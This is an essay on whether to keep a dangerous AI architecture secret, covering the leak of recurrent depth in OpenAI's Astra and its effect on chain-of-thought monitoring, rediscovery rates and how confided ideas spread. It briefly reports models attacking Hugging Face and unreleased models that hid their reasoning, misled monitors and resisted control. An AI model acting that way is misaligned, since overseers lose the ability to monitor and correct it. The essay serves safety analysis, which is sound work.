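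Research on looped models continued despite the July warning. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites several more papers from 2025 and 2026. One of them, from October 2025, was about scaling up looped language models, and its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had signed the warning. His co-authorship doesn't show how he weighed the risks, but the warning clearly hadn't made the subject off limits, even among its signers.

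On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model and would make its thinking harder to monitor. The outlet had learned of the technique from an anonymous source. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Hashim (2026) reported in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had also signed the July warning, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others told Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, that they were worried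 less about Astra than about the precedent, since rivals might copy the technique and take it further. These experts had a recent reason to care about readable reasoning, because investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that the reporting was confused and that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrent depth. OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 had, but Alexander supposes 120 for the sake of argument. Astra would then have at most 240 layers, or about 1,200 calculations in sequence, far below the 10,000 that would count as neuralese.

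This reassured some of the critics. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a detailed account of the episode, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the news very bad, then "great news" after Pachocki explained how little the depth had increased. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and asked for an industry-wide standard. But Hashim found that some people objected to even a small step in this direction because they wanted a norm against trading away readable reasoning for performance.

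OpenAI also made a broader promise in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company did not put a number on the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the July warning, had since joined OpenAI and attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence rather than its architecture. In the system card, OpenAI was also "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused a related increase in Astra's control over its written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more sceptical, because monitorability fell further than earlier trends would predict. One piece of evidence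 is a UK AI Security Institute test of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing anything down. Astra could solve problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, whereas its general ability suggested five to nine minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in the training data, so the result doesn't settle what caused the decline.

### What the early warning achieved

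Knowing about the idea early did not let forecasters judge reliably whether it would work. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* listed six arguments that companies would switch to neuralese and seven that they would not, and reached no firm conclusion. The models built so far had performed poorly on tests, and none had worked at scale. A prediction market gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI would think mainly in text. Less than a year later, OpenAI was using a mild form of recurrence in its best model. All these forecasters had Geiping's paper and code, which is more than most researchers told privately would get.

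The warning gave safety researchers a shared vocabulary and a reason to build tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered easy-to-run measures of whether a chain of thought is readable and complete, and listed a change of architecture among the threats to monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a larger set of tests at OpenAI. The company later ran those tests on Astra and published the results on the day of release, so outsiders learned immediately that monitoring had become less effective. This is probably the clearest benefit of the advance work. The researchers could do this work without a looped model because they were measuring a property they wanted to keep in any architecture.

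The vocabulary was less useful on the night of the leak. People who had read about neuralese recognised the danger quickly, but many assumed that Astra had gone much further than it had. They could have used the survey's definition to distinguish mild from extreme recurrence if OpenAI had disclosed the model's depth beforehand. Pachocki feared that the confusion might lead rivals to believe that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, and to abandon it too.

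Researchers made less progress on safeguards than on tests. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had proposed training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. More than a year after the July warning, Korbak said that chain-of-thought monitoring still had no good substitute, and OpenAI was still investigating methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. If researchers across several organisations could not produce a replacement in 14 months, five confidants working in secret should not count on doing so, unless their architecture poses a much easier problem.

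The hardest question is whether the warning persuaded OpenAI to use less recurrence than it otherwise would have. It plausibly did, because the company had senior people who understood the issue before it released Astra. Pachocki had signed the warning, and Korbak had again listed the move to wordless reasoning as a threat in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025), a talk given after joining OpenAI. But OpenAI also had ordinary engineering reasons to use only a small amount of recurrence, so it might have made a similar choice even if it cared nothing for monitoring. Alexander points out that loops use computing power that could go toward a longer chain of thought, and that nobody yet knows how to train a model to reason at length without words. Alexander also got a guess from an AI model that doubling a model's depth with real layers would be worth about eight times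 as much as doubling it with looped ones.

The warning did not prevent OpenAI from using the architecture, but its authors had not asked for a ban. They asked developers to consider the effect on monitoring and, if they released a model without a readable chain of thought, perhaps to document the decision. OpenAI could argue that this didn't apply to Astra, whose reasoning people can still mostly read. The system card's data and training section doesn't mention recurrent depth, and the public first heard of it through a leak. OpenAI employees and their critics joined in calling for a common commitment among the leading companies only after the story broke. Such a commitment could have existed a year earlier.

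Private disclosure would have made several of these gains harder to achieve. The July warning was influential because employees of rival companies signed it publicly, and Pachocki gave a figure for Astra's depth because reporters and researchers were asking. A researcher who had promised secrecy could have built the tests and argued against the architecture inside one company, but could not have used public pressure if the company went ahead.

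## How long a secret architecture stays secret

The shelf life of a secret architecture is the time from its first discovery until builders have the idea. One person who replied to Ozyrus in 2021 thought that secrets of this kind have short shelf lives, and that the discoverer is therefore "on the clock". The argument has five steps:

1. If one person has thought of an idea, somebody else has probably thought of it already, or of something very close.
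2. Even if the discoverer really is the first, other people will keep thinking of it.
3. Most of them, probably at least 95%, will do nothing with it.
4. Eventually somebody will act, by publishing the idea, starting to build it, or mentioning it to a person who does. One such person is enough, given some competence and luck.
5. The discoverer therefore has limited time, does not know how much, and may get little warning when it runs out.

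The conclusion follows from the premises, but the discoverer can't tell from them whether the time is short. Suppose the 95% guess is right, so that one in 20 people who have the idea acts on it. If ten new people have the idea each year, the average wait until somebody acts is two years. If only one does, the average wait is 20 years. These waits correspond to the high and low values of r, the yearly rate at which outsiders build the system, in the worked calculation. Time is limited in both cases, but a discoverer facing a two-year wait should probably make a different decision about whom to tell than one facing a 20-year wait.

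The reply also did not recommend telling people immediately. It described any disclosure, public or private, as irreversible, but also as probably the discoverer's main option.

### Rediscovery, leaks and products

A secret architecture can reach builders in three ways. Someone else can discover it independently, someone who knows it can leak it, or outsiders can work it out from a product a company has released. Telling confidants directly increases only the chance of a leak. Others can rediscover the architecture whether or not the discoverer talks, and nobody can work it out from a product until at least one builder has it. After that, how quickly outsiders work it out determines how long the first builder is the only one with it.

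Public-key cryptography is a well-documented case of rediscovery without a leak. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed in 1970 that this should be possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published essentially Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced essentially Cocks's method the following year.

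Outsiders therefore needed about six years to catch up with Ellis and less than four to catch up with Cocks. GCHQ's staff kept the agency's part secret until December 1997, long after others had found the idea. But they were bound by law and used to secrecy, which a discoverer's friends usually are not. The agency made little use of its head start, partly because computers were then too slow.

### How often people make the same discovery

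In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which two or more people had independently made the same discovery. Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science. A list of such cases can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. The second discovery can also take a long time. Charles Darwin wrote out the theory of natural selection in 1844 and confided it to a few friends, but Alfred Russel Wallace's letter describing the same theory did not reach him until 1858.

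Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often rivals finish the same work at about the same time in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a database, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams uploaded the same structure before a competitor's version became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects.

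They also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who guessed on average that a team had a 27% chance of being scooped, or beaten to publication, after submitting a paper. In the database, the chance was 3%. If the hidden period averages four months and the risk stays constant, 3% is roughly 9% a year, much closer to the low value of r than to the high one.

The true overlap must be larger, because the 5% figure leaves out teams that were still working when a rival published, or that gave up. Work on AI architectures could overlap more or less than work on proteins does. A protein has one right structure, and structural biologists can often see which proteins are worth solving, whereas nobody has a list of undiscovered architectures. But many more people and companies are now searching for better AI designs. The survey shows that even specialists can greatly overestimate how close their rivals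 are, so a discoverer who feels sure that somebody else has the idea may be making the same mistake.

### What software flaws show

Spies and criminals collect software flaws that the makers don't know about, so researchers have tried to measure how long these flaws stay secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study from the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The data came from a private group whose collection covered 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had become public.

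In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7% of the flaws that were still secret. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon put the average life of an exploit and its flaw at 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, perhaps because the dataset was small. The estimates are rough, because a constant 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years rather than 6.9.

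As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, the study also counted only flaws that became public, while the worry about keeping a flaw secret is that an adversary will find it and say nothing. Similarly, a company that rediscovers a dangerous architecture may tell nobody, so the original discoverer could believe the secret was safe while the company's engineers were building it.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined records of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the security software OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were reported by at least two different parties, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These shares cover the whole period of each dataset, so they are not comparable with RAND's yearly rate.

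In their data, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. An idea can apparently go unnoticed for years and then occur to several people at once, perhaps because a new tool or a related finding has drawn attention to it. So if nobody has built an architecture for five years, that is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody will build it in the next five.

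### What AI has done to rediscovery

By 2026 many people were searching for flaws with similar AI tools, and simultaneous discovery had become routine. In a forum comment, *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), longtime Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Maintainers also saw duplicate reports every day, "something that never happened before". According to new kernel documentation quoted in May in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI are found by several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

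Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that when one person finds a bug with AI tools, someone else has probably found it too (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026), which is close to the LessWrong argument. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen several independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the agreed silence before a fix is released.

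These accounts come from maintainers, who see the duplicates but not the flaws that only one person knows about. Different tools also seem to find different flaws. In November 2026, the security firm Echo gave the same three pieces of open-source software to three leading AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, all three models found only one of the 121 potential flaws, and 100 came from a single model. Each model ran only once, so repeated runs might have overlapped more. But the result suggests much of the duplication comes from people using the same tools in the same way.

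Someone who came up with an architecture while talking to a popular chatbot should therefore expect other users to come up with it too. An idea that depends on unusual knowledge, or on an experiment nobody else has run, may stay secret longer. Architectures are also harder to search for automatically than bugs. A tool can often confirm a bug by running a program, while confirming that an architecture works usually means training a model, perhaps a large one.

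### Ozyrus's year of silence

The idea that Ozyrus withheld is the closest thing to a test of the argument in the thread. Ozyrus wrote both the 2021 question and *ICA Simulacra*. In October 2021, Ozyrus mentioned working on a post about an architecture made from existing technology. *ICA Simulacra* fits that description and dates from around spring 2022, but it doesn't mention the earlier question, so the link is only a plausible guess. The essay was online by 6 April 2023.

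Ozyrus was unsure from the start whether the idea was a secret. In the original text, Ozyrus guessed that Facebook's AI researchers had already thought of it, but nobody had discussed it at the research organisation where Ozyrus worked. Seth Herd was keeping quiet about a similar idea before 2023, which supports the view that other people have probably thought of it.

By the time Ozyrus published, developers had already built parts of the design. OpenAI's chat models accepted a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role. Ozyrus matched this to the "identity" part of the design. OpenAI had also given its models tools, which covered some of the actions. The amount of text a model could take in at once had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 32,000. One commenter noted that LangChain, a company whose software helped people build such agents, had just raised $10 million. Other parts were still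 missing, including a model that runs continuously and regularly retrains on its own experience.

The architecture therefore stayed secret for about a year, or 18 months if this was the idea from 2021, and became public without anyone needing to leak it. This is unsurprising for a design that combined popular components in a fast-growing field. Ozyrus thought there was at least a 90% chance that the first weak AGI would use this architecture. The features that made it seem likely to work, such as its reliance on language models already in wide use, also made it easy for others to find.

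### From Q* to o1 and its imitators

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's work on reasoning models through a combination of a partial leak, a product and parallel research. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The leak revealed little more than the name, and many outsiders guessed that Q* combined Q-learning and A* search, two much older algorithms.

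On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The company said o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. On 20 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1. Alibaba followed a week later and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of the full R1 model and a paper explaining how it had trained it.

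OpenAI kept the main ingredients of o1 secret for at least ten months after the name leaked. The first close imitation appeared ten weeks after o1's release, and a working recipe was public after about four months. The release helped competitors even without the recipe, because it showed them that the approach was worth funding. But DeepSeek had published related work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, so it might have arrived at something similar anyway.

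Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that they had heard OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning with chain of thought. If a leading company can make that mistake about its closest rivals, a lone discoverer can easily make it too. Companies can also know more than their publications suggest. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI and Anthropic both knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google's DeepMind published them.

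### The value of inside information

Buck and Anders work at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In their May 2026 post, they mainly try to estimate how much an outside safety researcher misses. Buck imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with the usual access to its private information, and a crystal ball that showed everything Buck would otherwise know some number of months later. The two seemed equally useful to Buck for making AI go well when the crystal ball showed about 2.5 months ahead. AI company employees whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

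Buck ranked three kinds of information by value. The most valuable was how companies train their models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how the companies make decisions. The second was early knowledge of what new models can do. OpenAI, for example, finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Buck put algorithms and architecture last, because models with public weights were not far behind the secret ones, and because none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 seemed important for understanding alignment.

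The estimate is a considered guess, and Buck was not very sure of it. It also describes a well-connected researcher who already hears rumours and talks to company employees, so most outsiders would gain more from the job. An employee learns about only one company, and not everything there. Above all, the 2.5 months measures how useful all the information is together, so we can infer little from it about how long any particular secret lasts. Q* was an important secret and lasted four times as long.

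Four months after the post in which Buck claimed that architecture matters least, the news about recurrent depth in Astra showed that an architecture change could matter a great deal to people who monitor models. Buck had limited the claim to the transformer-like designs then in use, and a discoverer who fears a new architecture presumably thinks it falls outside that group.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post also doubted that there are few secrets. The commenter believed that AI companies had successfully kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more information passed between the companies than from them to everyone else. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with the small gap between secret and public models, unless copying from the secret models' outputs explained it. If the commenter is right, an architecture could spread among the builders best able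 to use it while safety researchers outside the companies heard nothing.

### Secrets that may last longer

The known cases are biased towards short-lived secrets, because people can study a secret only after it comes out. If nobody had rediscovered public-key cryptography, GCHQ might never have announced it, and nobody could have listed it as a short-lived secret. RAND's study partly avoids this problem because the private group's collection included flaws that were still secret when the study ended. That may be one reason the flaws stayed secret for years on average, while the AI cases above lasted between a few months and 18 months.

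An architecture may also stay secret longer if few people are researching the approach that leads to it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, makes this case for what he calls brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, very different from a language model's, that could produce AI far beyond human ability. Nobody has worked out how the algorithm functions, despite decades of effort and billions of dollars. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety expect language models to reach that level instead.

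Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. His main reply is that the brain uses at least one important learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first become possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

Byrnes expects language models to help people search for brain-like AGI, much as search engines do, but not to discover it themselves. If he is wrong, an idea that human researchers have missed for decades could be found much sooner once AI systems start looking for it.

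Byrnes also thinks the final stage would be fast. Once brain-like AGI did anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, would take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. Training it might need only one consumer graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could do it. He thinks a single group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could use that lead to move more carefully, but would probably gain months at best. An idea like this could therefore take decades to rediscover and still leave almost no time to respond after a leak.

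Ideas that need several unusual choices should also stay secret longer. Suppose a design depends on three choices, each of which one researcher in ten would make. If the choices are independent, only one researcher in a thousand would make all three. In practice they may not be independent, because someone who makes two of them can publish a promising result and leave the third to others. *ICA Simulacra* lost much of its secrecy this way, as companies released its parts separately.

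A delay of a few months can also be valuable, even if the idea is certain to get out. Korbak and colleagues published their warning about preserving readable reasoning in July 2025, ten months after o1 appeared. Safety researchers who had known the method behind Q* in November 2023 could have started working on the problem ten months before o1's release. Buck and Anders expect time to matter even more if AI starts speeding up AI research. Being two months behind could then make much of a safety researcher's work irrelevant, and the leading company might also become more secretive.

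### How shelf life affects the decision to tell

If an architecture would stay secret only briefly anyway, telling people about it does less harm, but they also have less time to do anything useful. The table below uses the earlier model to show the size of both effects, again with five confidants and a 2% yearly chance that each causes the idea to reach a builder.

| Average wait if the discoverer stays silent | How much sooner it comes, on average, after telling five people | Chance that the system is still unbuilt a year after telling them |
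|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 days | 12% |
| 2 years | 4 months | 55% |
| 20 years | 13 years | 86% |

When others are six months away, telling the five researchers shortens the delay by nine days on average. The researchers would probably not have time to develop a new safeguard that takes a year, but they could still check the idea, write a test for the property that makes it dangerous, or talk to a company that is about to build it. If others are 20 years away, the researchers would probably have time to develop the safeguard, but telling them would remove most of that delay.

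The two-year case is a more reasonable trade if the confidants have a specific piece of work they can finish within a year. But a discoverer can rarely tell which row applies. The evidence above supports estimates from a few months, for a fashionable combination of existing parts, to decades, for an idea like Byrnes's.

Silence can be broken later, so a discoverer who suspects the architecture will stay secret for a long time can wait and confide in someone when others seem to be getting close. Ozyrus could see signs of this in 2023, when similar agents appeared online. The signs may be much harder to read when a company is building the architecture. Outsiders heard of Q* ten months before o1 was released, but someone who had privately found the same method could not have known from the name that OpenAI had it too.

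## How a confided idea spreads

A confidant can let an idea reach a builder without meaning any harm. They may tell a friend, who tells a colleague at an AI company, or they may take a job at such a company. They may warn a manager, an official or a reporter because they think somebody has to act. They may only hint that the idea exists, and a builder may work out the rest. A thief may also copy their notes. The worked calculation combined all of these into one yearly rate, m, which hides how different they are. For example, a discreet confidant may never gossip but still feel obliged to raise the alarm.

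### Friends of friends

Suppose the discoverer tells n people, and everyone who hears the idea passes it on to k new people on average. The first n people tell nk others, who tell nk² others, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

n + nk + nk² + … = n/(1 − k)

With five first confidants, ten people end up knowing if k = 0.5, and 25 if k = 0.8. If k is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the total is limited only by the number of people who might be interested. When k is high, a small change in it has a large effect. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 halves the total, as would telling half as many people at the start.

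In the worked calculation, when nobody else was close, telling five people gave a 26% chance that somebody would build the system within two years. If the idea quickly spread to 25 people, all with the same m, the chance would be 67%. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because ideas take time to spread and a friend of a friend may remember only part of the design.

Nobody has measured k for AI architectures, but Cowan (2014), in *Secrets and Misperceptions*, measured it for two personal secrets in a survey of 1,640 American adults. Of the people who knew about someone else's miscarriage, 31% had passed the news on, to an average of 2.73 people each, so k was about 0.85. For abortions, which carry more stigma, only 16% had passed the news on, to an average of 2.22 people each, so k was 0.35. By the formula, news first told to five people would reach about 33 in total for a miscarriage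 and eight for an abortion. Some of the people told may already have known, which would make these totals too high.

Of the people who knew about a miscarriage, 69% told nobody, but the other 31% told enough people to bring the average number told close to 1. One friend's discretion is therefore poor evidence that the next four friends will be discreet.

Cowan also found that people choose sympathetic listeners, whether the secret is their own or someone else's. Nearly 60% of respondents who thought abortion should be generally available knew a woman who had had one, compared with fewer than 40% of those who wanted it banned outright. A confidant who passes on a dangerous architecture will probably choose someone else who worries about AI. That person is unlikely to want the system built, but may well work for a company that could build it.

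### How often confidants talk

The best figures on how often people break confidences are in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (Salerno and Slepian, 2022). The researchers asked 152 people about 20 kinds of secret, from drug use to planning a surprise. The participants had heard 1,843 secrets directly from the people concerned and passed on 475 of them, or 26%. In a companion study of secrets people had learned by any route, the figure was 30%. Salerno told ASU News (2022) that they had expected directly confided secrets to be much safer.

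If confidants treated an architecture the same way, and each decided independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of five would tell somebody. The number of people who eventually heard would depend on how many each talker told. If 26% of hearers talk and each talker tells two people, k (the average number of people each hearer tells) is 0.52, and about ten people hear in total, including the original five. If each talker tells three, the total is about 23. If each tells four, k is just above 1.

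These comparisons are rough because the participants reported on personal secrets they had known for varying lengths of time. The 26% is not a yearly rate, and it includes cases where someone told only a spouse. A researcher who has agreed to keep a technical idea quiet may be more careful, but people may also forget or hide some of the confidences they have broken.

Salerno and Slepian mainly studied why people reveal others' secrets. In one experiment, participants imagined that a friend had asked them to keep a secret. When the secret was something they would consider morally wrong, 34% said they would tell somebody, compared with 14% when it wasn't. The researchers attribute this to moral outrage and a wish to see the person punished. With real confided secrets, outrage was still associated with telling, but immoral secrets were no more likely to be revealed overall, perhaps because people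 also felt more loyalty when the secret was serious.

People may also pass on a secret to protect someone. In the companion study, participants most often revealed that a person had lied (46%), hurt somebody (40%) or harmed themselves (40%). Salerno and Slepian suggest that some of them were trying to get help or to prevent harm to a third party, and a safety researcher might have a similar reason.

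According to *Revealing secrets*, a research review by Nguyen and Slepian (2022), confidants are more discreet when they have a good relationship with the person who confided in them, and more likely to tell a third person they feel close to. For a researcher, that third person could be a partner or a long-standing collaborator.

It is less clear whether asking for secrecy helps, and Nguyen and Slepian list this as an open question. *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* (Bergman, 2026) cites a 1991 study in which the words "Don't tell anyone, but…" made people more likely to pass information on, because it seemed more valuable. A discoverer who explains why an architecture must stay secret will almost inevitably make it sound valuable.

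### Grimes's model of long-lived secrets

Grimes's conspiracy model does supply yearly leak rates, though for very different secrets. Grimes supposed that N people know a secret and that each has a chance p of exposing it in a year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

For a small group, φ is almost exactly Np, which corresponds to nm in the worked calculation. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

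| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum yearly leak rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000004 |
| Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.000004 |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.00025 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. Five people could keep one for about 2,500 years at the same risk.

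The rates are so low mostly because the headcounts are inflated. PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years, so their leak rates differ sixtyfold only because one is divided by 30,000 people and the other by 500. Only 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Counting only them would give a leak rate of about 0.4% a year, roughly a thousand times the PRISM figure and a fifth of the 2% in the worked calculation.

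Readers found other faults within days. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the original formula let the chance of exposure fall over time when the number of conspirators shrank, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's correction that March didn't change the results for groups of constant size, which include the figures above. Another commenter in the thread objected that three such different rates can't support a general one. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest.

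Grimes's cases are all secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares generalizing from such cases to believing that all toupees look bad because one never notices the good ones. This bias makes the estimated leak rate too high, while the inflated headcounts make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) adds that insiders may tell friends, lovers or relatives without the secret ever becoming public. A conspiracy can survive a few such rumours, but an architecture needs to reach only one person who would build it, and a friend might be that person. Grimes's rates leave out these private leaks, so they would be a poor guide to m even if his headcounts were right.

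### Job moves and theft

A confidant who joins an AI company takes the idea along. They may intend to keep their promise, but when colleagues ask which research directions look promising, they will find it hard to answer as they would have before they knew. If each of five confidants has a 10% chance per year of joining a company that could build the system, there is a 93% chance that at least one will join within five years.

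People in AI change jobs often. In November 2025, Axios' *AI+* (2025) described leading figures who were dissatisfied with their jobs at large technology companies and had started their own companies. In February 2026, so many people were leaving Elon Musk's company xAI that Axios' *AI+* (2026) acknowledged that readers might have lost track. A discoverer who confides in someone at a non-profit can't assume that person will still work there in two years, let alone for the 20 years that an unusual idea might stay secret.

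Companies worry about this too, and they can sue. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the first version of the case against OpenAI, largely because xAI had alleged little about OpenAI's own conduct. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China.

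These cases show that companies consider the information worth fighting over, but not how often employees take it. They also suggest that the law would do little to protect a confided architecture. xAI and the prosecutors in Ding's case could point to copied files, but a confidant can pass on an idea without copying anything. A discoverer who relied on a friend's word would have no security logs and probably no contract. Even if the discoverer won a lawsuit, the new employer's engineers would still know the idea.

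Written notes create a different risk, since every confidant who keeps a copy gives a thief another place to look. Confidants can also expose their notes by accident. In 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store, and five researchers sharing a document could make a similar mistake.

### Warnings to managers, officials and the press

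A safety researcher inside an AI company may tell a manager about a dangerous architecture so the company can avoid or prepare for it. This is reasonable, but it gives the idea directly to a builder. If the manager ignores the warning, the researcher may then tell people outside the company. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed flaws in the FBI's forensic tests, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. Insiders who objected to what they knew exposed all three scandals that Grimes studied.

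Private warnings to officials can also become public. In March 2026, NDTV relayed an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned the government about its unreleased Mythos model, which the company feared would make large cyberattacks more likely.

AI company staff have been talking to reporters for some time. In 2025 CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals about companies putting products ahead of safety research, some anonymously because they had no permission to speak (NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*). By February 2026, some researchers were resigning in protest or voicing their fears in public (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). In August an unnamed source described researchers' "real concern internally" after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

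The largest such disclosure came on 24 November 2026, when Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reported that some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

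OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt its own interests. Members of Congress quickly took up the story. Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak to the public directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. Staff who believe their managers aren't listening will have noticed how well this got the attention of the companies and Congress.

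The sources seem to have been fairly careful about what they revealed. The published accounts describe what the models could do and how they misbehaved, but not how to build one. The anonymous source for the September story about Astra, however, named the technique, recurrent depth. Even the November report was of some use to competitors. It described an unreleased Claude model that had helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* repeated the account. This gave rivals who had doubted that AI could do this soon a reason to try harder.

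Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story but a small share of the two companies' staff. If 5,000 people knew about these problems, 25 sources would be one in 200. They were also reporting on employers who intended to keep going, rather than breaking a promise to a friend who had confided a dangerous idea.

### Why it can be enough to know that something works

A builder who learns only that an architecture works may gain almost as much as one who gets the whole design. Suppose a company could test an unproven architecture for $10 million, and success would be worth $100 million. If the company thinks the chance of success is 2%, the expected payoff is only $2 million, so it won't try. Then a reliable source reveals that somebody has made the architecture work. The company's engineers raise their estimate to 70%, which makes the expected profit $60 million. With the full design,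 the chance might be 90% and the expected profit $80 million. In this example, knowing only that the architecture works is worth three-quarters as much to the company as having the full design.

Knowing that a design can work also gives engineers a reason to persist. After two failed training runs, they will look for the mistake, whereas they might abandon the design if they weren't sure it could work. The release of o1 helped OpenAI's competitors in this way before any of them knew how to build a similar model.

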